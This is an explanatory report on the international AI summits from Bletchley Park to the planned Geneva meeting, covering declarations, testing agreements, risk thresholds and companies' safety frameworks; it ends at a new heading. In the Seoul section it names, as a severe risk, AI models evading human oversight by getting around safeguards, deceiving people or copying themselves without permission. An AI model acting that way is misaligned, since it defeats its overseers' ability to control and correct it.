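# The international AI summits: origins, outcomes and who takes part

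## What are the international AI summits?

The international AI summits are meetings where governments discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its codebreaking centre in the Second World War. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland is due to hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Presidents, prime ministers and other ministers attend, along with AI company executives, researchers and civil society groups. Each meeting so far has produced a joint text that governments endorsed.

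| Date | Place | Official name | Host or co-hosts | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, followed by a ministerial statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
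| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, or New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | – |
| 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | – | United Arab Emirates | – |

The series has no official name. Each host names its own meeting, so "AI Action Summit" refers only to the Paris meeting, though people often use it for the others. Slides from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, call the 2027 meeting the "Swiss AI Action Summit" (*Side event AI4Good Global Summit*, 2026), but the Swiss government has settled on "Geneva AI Summit". Katharina Frey of the Swiss foreign ministry attributed the choice to the country's neutrality, in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

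Accounts differ on the dates of the New Delhi summit because the event ran longer than its diplomatic part. ThePrint (2026) gave 16 to 20 February, with an exhibition open until the 21st. The copy of the declaration that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) carries the dates 18 to 19 February.

The gaps between summits have also grown. Participants at Bletchley Park wanted a summit every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Only the Seoul summit came close to that schedule. Nearly nine months passed between Seoul and Paris and a year between Paris and New Delhi, and sixteen months separate New Delhi from Geneva.

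### How a summit works

No rule determines who hosts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, described the choice as ad hoc. In practice, a government volunteers and is announced as host at the previous summit. On the opening day at Bletchley Park, the British government announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person one a year later (*Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023). In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Switzerland would host the 2027 summit and mentioned the Emirates as host for 2028. His government had said the month before that the financing was in place, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit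 on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The host then decides what the meeting is about. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the Seoul summit by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the British theme of safety. Months before the Paris summit, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. The Swiss announced "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for Geneva in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Velasco and colleagues saw a risk that a host that sets the agenda with little input from others may get decisive results but serve only its own national interests.

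Hosts also decide whom to invite. South Korea and Britain reused the Bletchley guest list for Seoul. CSIS noted that they invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session. France invited a much wider group, and participants came from more than 100 countries.

Most of the drafting is over before the leaders arrive. Each head of government has a personal representative for such meetings, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas and their staff negotiate the joint text in the preceding weeks. Little of this is public, but the European Union signs as a body and needs its member states' approval first, so some records are available. *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice from the Council of the European Union, shows that the member states began a written vote on the Paris text on 5 February 2025 and finished it the next evening, with every delegation in favour. The summit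 opened four days later. The version that the Council circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" where the number of countries would go. The final text, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), differs very little. It fills in the number and replaces a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with a vaguer one about taking note of discussions elsewhere.

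The New Delhi papers look much the same. A draft of 10 February 2026, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the published declaration apart from small language corrections, and lists the endorsing countries only as A, B and C. Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, when most people had expected it on the Friday. Since the wording had barely changed in eleven days, the delay was probably about who would endorse it, though that is an inference from the drafts.

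Leaders and ministers may meet separately at a summit and issue separate texts, as they did most clearly in Seoul. On the first day, Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a leaders' session by video, where a few AI companies presented their safety measures. Digital ministers met in person on the second day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, lists ten countries and the EU in the leaders' declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the EU in the ministers' statement of the following day.

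Companies, academics and campaigners have the most room to take part in the other events organised around this core. South Korea's foreign ministry ran an all-day AI Global Forum in the same place as the ministers' meeting. France opened working groups in the months between summits and added affiliated events to its own summit, and India ran its exhibition. The Swiss plan a series of preliminary meetings, called "Road to Geneva", open to businesses, researchers and civil society. One of their official partners is also preparing a side event, announced in digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

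The summits have no underlying treaty, permanent secretariat or member states. Velasco and colleagues called them an improvised sequence and argued that improvising had helped at first, because governments joined readily when they gave up no autonomy and each host put its leader's prestige behind the event. But improvising also makes the results uneven. Hosts differ in money, contacts and knowledge of the subject, and no standing office checks whether governments or companies have done what they promised at the last meeting. Their memo therefore recommended a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next, and a "troika" in which the past, present and next hosts plan together.

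### What a declaration is, and what it can do

A declaration is a joint text in which governments state what they believe and intend. It is a political statement and creates no legal duty. Parliaments do not ratify it, and courts cannot enforce it. EU officials classify these texts as non-binding instruments. The Council's notice on the Paris vote is labelled "NBI", and the title of the corresponding New Delhi file on the Austrian Parliament's website, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), gives the abbreviation in full.

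In summit declarations, governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "take note", whereas treaties say that the parties "shall" do something. The drafters in New Delhi attached the word "voluntary" to every initiative they listed except two handbooks. A footnote to the Paris draft limited the statement to civil applications of AI, excluding military uses, and its drafters added that earlier summits had taken the same approach.

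Summit hosts have used different terms for the countries that sign their declarations. Britain listed "countries represented", France "signatory countries" and India "endorsing countries". All are usually called signatories, and signing has no legal effect in any of the three cases. A government can also add its name long after a summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, as the UK government recorded in its updated copy of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

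Declarations are still useful, first for putting a subject on the agenda. The Bletchley text gave governments a shared definition of *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do harm. A model that met this definition in 2023 may no longer meet it, because the most advanced models have improved. Six months later, ministers in Seoul built much of their statement on safety around the same term. Later hosts can drop a subject just as easily, and the term "frontier AI" is absent from both the Paris and New Delhi statements.

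A declaration can also help to create a body. An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first in the run-up to the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that its purpose was to build public-sector capability for safety testing and research. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU wrote that they hoped to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety. By January 2025 such a network existed, and Velasco and colleagues counted institutes or their equivalents from nine countries, plus the EU's AI Office, as members. The governments might have set it up anyway, but the Seoul text gave their officials a written instruction from their leaders to do so.

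The third use is to give critics a promise they can quote. The ministers in Seoul said they planned to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Nobody can sue over the omission, but a journalist or an opposition politician can compare the two documents and point it out.

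How much this amounts to depends on the text. Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by Daily Sabah (2026), found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration, and a government risks little by endorsing such a document. Even so, governments act as though endorsing these texts has consequences. When Italy voted for the Paris statement, it filed a note for the minutes reserving the right to decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI" platform announced in the statement, because it said it had too few details. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement at all.

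### Other meetings with similar names

Several other gatherings are easy to mistake for these summits, especially AI for Good. The International Telecommunication Union launched it in 2017 and holds it every year in Geneva, with Switzerland as co-convener and support from more than 50 UN partners. It focuses on practical applications of AI in fields such as health, education and disaster response, and its programme includes start-up showcases, competitions and national pavilions, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre*. In 2027 it will take place back-to-back with the Geneva AI Summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), so the two are likely to be confused more often.

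A third Geneva meeting, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is separate from both. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. It first met in July 2026, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue is a UN process, whereas the host government runs each summit.

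China's World AI Conference is an annual event in Shanghai, part trade fair and part policy forum. The Kigali summit, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025, dealt with AI in Africa. Neither is part of the series, but governments at the Paris summit named both in the last paragraph of their statement, along with AI for Good and a UNESCO forum in Thailand on AI ethics, as places to follow up on what they had agreed.

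Malaysia hosted a regional summit, the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit, in Kuala Lumpur in August 2025, while it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental organisation. ASEAN has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. A government's attendance at the Kuala Lumpur summit does not show whether it attended the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi.

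## Why did Britain call the first summit, and what was agreed at Bletchley Park?

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use, in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. As the public adopted these tools, governments began "scrambling to get ahead", according to Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI*.

Some researchers thought the technology was moving too fast. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It collected more than 31,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who would later chair the summits' scientific report, signed early, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. At the end of May, hundreds of AI experts signed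 a second appeal, a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the best-known developers of advanced models. Their joint statement, quoted in The National (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

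Two weeks later, on 7 June, Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington. The government was open that both concern about the risks and ambition for Britain had shaped the decision. Its *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning of the week before and said that no country could deal with the risks alone. But much of the announcement was about Britain. It ranked the country third in the world in AI, credited Brexit with letting it act faster, and welcomed new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic. The following week Sunak told technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

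### Why the summit covered only frontier AI

In September the government published five objectives, four of them about the safety of frontier AI. The government wanted participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks, agree on a process for international collaboration, identify safety measures for individual organisations, find subjects for joint research, and show how safe AI could do good around the world.

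The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) narrowed the subject further, to two categories of risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions.

Officials said they chose these two because much more powerful models might appear soon, and even the people building them found their capabilities hard to predict. The government said other harms, such as bias, misinformation and large-scale job automation, already had forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that supports AI research) and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries were drafting guidance for AI developers. It did not want to duplicate their work. It also planned for only about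 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came.

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that leaders had to prepare for extreme risks from AI, even if they were unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. He thought the case was stronger because many AI developers were themselves warning of these risks. He conceded that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, and he told the public not to lose sleep over it.

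He did not think this meant Britain needed a law, because governments could hardly write sensible rules for a technology they did not yet fully understand. The summit was therefore never meant to produce binding rules. Instead, he proposed that governments agree on a statement about the nature of the risks, and that an expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, report on the science. He also announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute to test models, because only the companies were testing them then.

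### The dispute over inviting China

In its June announcement, Britain had spoken of working with "likeminded allies", which did not obviously include China. According to Global Times, a Chinese state-run outlet, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported over the summer that Britain was keen to invite China and that Japan and Britain disagreed about it.

Britain invited China in September. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that the government could not protect the British public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. The timing was awkward because the press had just revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China.

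The loudest objections came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, also report that Bob Seely, a Conservative MP and critic of Beijing, disagreed with them. He accepted that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he thought it a mistake to exclude the country before talks began. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

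The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Truss doubted that China would keep promises, whereas Sunak mainly wanted a common description of the risks, which is useful even to governments that do not trust each other. Britain was much more cautious about China when the summit turned to practical cooperation on testing. On the first day, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them.

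It is still a little unclear which meetings China joined on the second day. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, took part on the first day. On the second, he was missing from the official list, the handshakes and the group photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak why China had been shut out. The day after the summit, Wu's ministry said he had taken part on the second day, Reuters (2023) reported in *China took part in leaders AI meeting*. Reuters took this to mean the session that Sunak chaired, but the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, was also due to lead ministerial meetings that day. Britain would not comment on individual countries. China did not join the understanding on testing, and Wu's ministry declined to say why.

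### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The governments published their declaration on the opening day. The UK government listed them as 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU. Cuéllar (2023) called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, though he added that the British had not come close to solving every policy problem.

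The Bletchley Declaration begins with everyday uses of AI rather than frontier models. Governments noted that people already encounter AI systems in housing, employment, health and justice, and that these uses carry significant risks. They said that issues including fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and bias need attention, and called all of them "critically important". They also mentioned deceptive content.

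The governments then turned to frontier AI, which they defined by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The British paper before the summit had treated narrow AI as a related but somewhat separate concern, while the final text included harmful narrow systems in the definition. Governments set no figure for computing power and named no test that a model has to pass, so the definition describes the kind of system they had in mind but would not settle a disputed case.

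The Bletchley Declaration gives two ways in which frontier AI models could do damage. One is intentional misuse, and the other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted from it. According to the declaration, both risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The governments that signed it were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making existing risks such as disinformation worse.

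The declaration then warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of these models. Journalists and campaigners quote this sentence more than any other. The wording is strong for a text that both the US and China accepted, but milder than what Sunak and the company heads had put their names to in May, because the declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Governments could accept "catastrophic" without taking a side on whether AI might end humanity.

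Governments affirmed that everyone involved in AI has a role in its safety, but that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. They only "encouraged" developers to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, so a company could keep its plans secret without breaking any commitment.

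The agenda for future work has two parts:

- **Understanding the risks.** Governments would identify the safety risks that concern them all and build a shared, scientific understanding of them, which they would keep up to date as the models improved.
- **Making policy.** Each country would develop policies suited to the risks, including more transparency from companies, better ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing, and public bodies with the skills to use them.

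Governments qualified the second part by recognising that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and elsewhere in the text they recommended proportionate regulation that favours innovation. No government had to change course, which helps to explain how the EU, which was about to adopt a detailed AI law, could endorse the same document as a British government that wanted no new law yet.

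The Bletchley Declaration covers developing countries in part of one paragraph. Governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help poorer countries build AI skills and use the technology for sustainable growth, but they attached no money or target to this. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners put £80 million into a programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also recorded participants' concern, missing from the declaration, that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI themselves and will still feel its effects.

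### The second day and the understanding on testing

On 2 November Sunak met a smaller group of leaders and company executives. US Vice-President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni came in person. Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida joined online, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

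The main result was an understanding on testing, which Britain published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). These were the participants:

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |

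Governments and companies agreed that the risks of new models should be carefully assessed before and after release. The companies acknowledged their responsibility to design and run safety tests and to reduce the risks they found. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. They planned to invest in public testing, work towards common methods and standards, and, when it was safe, share results with the countries where a company would release its model.

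Each government took on this role only for models developed in its own country, so most of the work would fall to the United States, where most of these companies are based. Other governments could hope to see the results but had no guarantee that they would.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The Chair's Summary likewise had participants agreeing to "state-led testing of the next generation of models". The statement itself, which Britain issued in its own name as chair, is weaker. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. It sets no deadline for access to a model and does not say what should happen if testers find something dangerous, so a company could take part in good faith, receive an alarming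 result and still release its model. The statement did establish the principle that companies should not be the only judges of whether their models are safe.

According to the British summary, the companies also made a more specific promise to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Several had already published their safety policies on 27 October, at the government's urging.

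Participants also discussed tougher measures, but put them off to the summits in South Korea and France. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that governments should presume any model above a certain level of capability to be dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Some proposed testing models during training and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants disagreed about open-source models, which might be harder to make safe but also allow more people to study them.

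### What critics said at the time

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) and two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised the letter. The other signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international trade union federations, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

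Their main complaint was that the government had focused on distant risks rather than present ones. They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for loans because of their postcode. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported that Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group also criticised British public bodies for using automated systems that exposed people to error and bias. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that most of the risks of frontier AI applied equally to the narrower systems companies were already selling.

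The organisers had partly answered this criticism in advance, saying that a focus on the frontier did "not minimise" other harms and that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those. After the summit they reported that participants saw no conflict between dealing with frontier risks and existing ones. The declaration partly supports them, since it mentions present harms first. But its two-part agenda is explicitly for frontier risk, and it sets out nothing similar for bias and privacy, so the critics were right that it acknowledged present harms without including them in the plan of work.

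The signatories also thought the summit was too close to industry. They wrote that frontier systems were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Sunak shared some of this worry, saying that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and he offered the new institute as the remedy. But the institute could test a model before release only if its developer provided access. Sunak was proud that companies had given Britain "privileged access" to their models, though they had done so voluntarily and could withdraw it.

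Critics also objected to who was invited. The letter called the summit a "closed door event", and Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation". The government replied that a useful discussion had to be small, and that it had held four events beforehand to hear from more people. Its partners for those events were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, none of which represents workers.

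The government did, however, invite some researchers who shared its critics' concerns. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both study the harms of AI already in use. It also includes the AI Now Institute, which Cantwell-Corn named as a signatory of the open letter. The TUC's complaint about unions is harder to answer.

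Some objected mainly to the absence of law. Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, noted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that Sunak called legislation premature while the EU, the United States and China were already introducing rules. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, whose government was in the testing group, welcomed the work in a press release from the UK government (2023) but warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

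## What did governments and companies promise in Seoul, and have they kept it?

Governments and companies issued four texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a different group stood behind almost every one:

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | General aims for AI policy |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the declaration | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
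| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, with a plan for risk thresholds |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | Sixteen companies, later twenty | How companies will handle severe risks from their own models |

The leaders in the first group came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. These were the same governments that had joined the British understanding on testing six months earlier. According to the Australian Government's copy of the texts, they supported the creation of AI safety institutes and recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI. They only "noted" the companies' commitments and did not offer to enforce them.

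The Statement of Intent is narrower. The leaders wanted their countries' testing methods to be compatible, and listed steps that "may" help, such as exchanging information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and writing tests together. The plan for an international network of institutes comes from this text.

Seventeen more countries joined the ministers' text, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the text.

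### How innovation and inclusivity became aims

Britain had deliberately kept the Bletchley Park summit narrow. In Seoul, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers then organised their statement under those three headings.

The ministers used "innovation" to mean investment, research and skilled workers, along with access to AI resources for small companies, universities and individuals. They wanted to use AI in public services and in industries such as manufacturing and finance. They also encouraged energy-efficient models and low-power chips. This suited South Korea, which has a large chip industry. Its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised to share successful examples of low-power chips with other countries.

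Inclusivity was about how the benefits of AI are shared. The ministers promised to support AI education and cooperation with developing countries on research and training, and to reflect different languages and cultures in how people build AI. They did not specify funding or deadlines.

Safety still took up the most space, with six numbered paragraphs, compared with four for innovation and three for inclusivity. But the wider agenda also offered something to governments without frontier developers, which could do little about the safety of frontier models beyond asking for information. That may be one reason many more countries signed the ministers' text than the leaders' text, although the hosts had also invited more countries.

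### The governments' plan for risk thresholds

Governments' most specific promise in Seoul concerned *risk thresholds*, which are stated levels of capability or risk beyond which a model is too dangerous without further safeguards. The ministers planned to identify these thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and to define the capabilities that could take a model past them. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

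They described two dangers. A model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. A model could also evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

The ministers were concerned with what a model can do for someone when they addressed weapons, and added its "propensity", meaning what it tends to do, when they addressed oversight. The distinction affects testing because a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, and a test that shows the ability is little indication of how often the behaviour will occur.

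This was easier to test than the Bletchley Declaration, which named only broad areas of concern. It was also narrower in one respect, because the ministers in Seoul did not include cyberattacks among their examples of severe risk, although governments at Bletchley Park had been especially worried about cybersecurity.

"Meaningfully assist" is not yet a threshold, however. Officials would still have had to decide who receives the help, how much help is too much, and what to compare it with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects the answers that companies have given on biological weapons, and they vary:

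- Anthropic, in the policy it had at the time, asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
- OpenAI also considers novices, but compares the model's help with the tools that were available in 2021.
- G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, sets the bar at someone with only introductory biology experience, and adds the design of new and much more damaging weapons.
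- Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical, and takes into account whether the model is helping a PhD-level expert or someone with less skill.

With a shared government definition, these companies would have known which of these questions to ask. The British government presented the plan as though the main decision had already been made. According to its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

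Officials may have worked on thresholds even though the Paris statement contains none. The ministers had promised only proposals "for consideration", which officials could have exchanged without publishing. If such proposals existed, they did not become a position that governments were willing to sign in Paris.

Thresholds did later become part of regulation. AI companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable "risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In both cases the company sets the thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted governments to help set them.

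### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

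Four more companies joined shortly before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI were on the updated British list.

There was already reason to doubt the companies' promises in May 2024. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let testers examine their models before release, but Politico reported in April that three of them had still not given the British institute this access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department about this, and asked when it would push for mandatory rules. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

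The companies promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. They also made eight numbered commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, gives in full. Nearly all leave the company some room:

| Clause | What the company promises | How much room it has |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | It assesses them before and during training only "as appropriate" |
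| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are | It sets them itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | It chooses the safeguards |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risks below it | It judges whether the remaining risk is low enough |
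| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | It decides how much to spend |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | It designs its own internal rules |
| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments | It can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders are involved in checking its work | It need only explain how they are involved "if at all" |

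Clauses II to IV work together. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to help a novice make a biological weapon, then tests a new model and finds that the model could do so. The company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests and monitoring what people ask it, and tests again. If the remaining risk is below the threshold, the company may go ahead. If no safeguards can bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

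That is the strongest promise in any of the Seoul texts, but it depends entirely on clause II. If a company sets its threshold very high, or defines it too vaguely to test, it may never have to stop. The signatories seem to have anticipated this, because they agreed that thresholds should come with an explanation and specific examples, and that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

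The commitments have two other limits. They cover only frontier AI, so a company whose models have fallen behind the most advanced ones can argue that it has nothing to report. The signatories also said their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly.

### Who published a safety framework

Three of the original sixteen companies had a safety framework before or around the time they signed. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024). Magic published one in July 2024, before it joined the commitments. No other company had published one by September 2024.

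Most of the other companies waited for the deadline or missed it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the 10 February deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), citing the group's tracker, reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

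The six companies that failed were probably those without a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled while xAI's framework was still a draft, lists eleven companies that had published one. Ten were among the original sixteen, which leaves IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

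Nvidia published later. It had joined only three days before the summit, so its delay is easier to excuse than Mistral's, which had nearly nine months. By December 2025 the position was as follows:

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower or more general | IBM, Samsung |
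| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Published counts of the companies that broke this promise differ on whether to include those in the middle row. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, apparently including IBM and Samsung, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only the six in the bottom row. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had one of Europe's best-known AI companies.

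### What the frameworks contain
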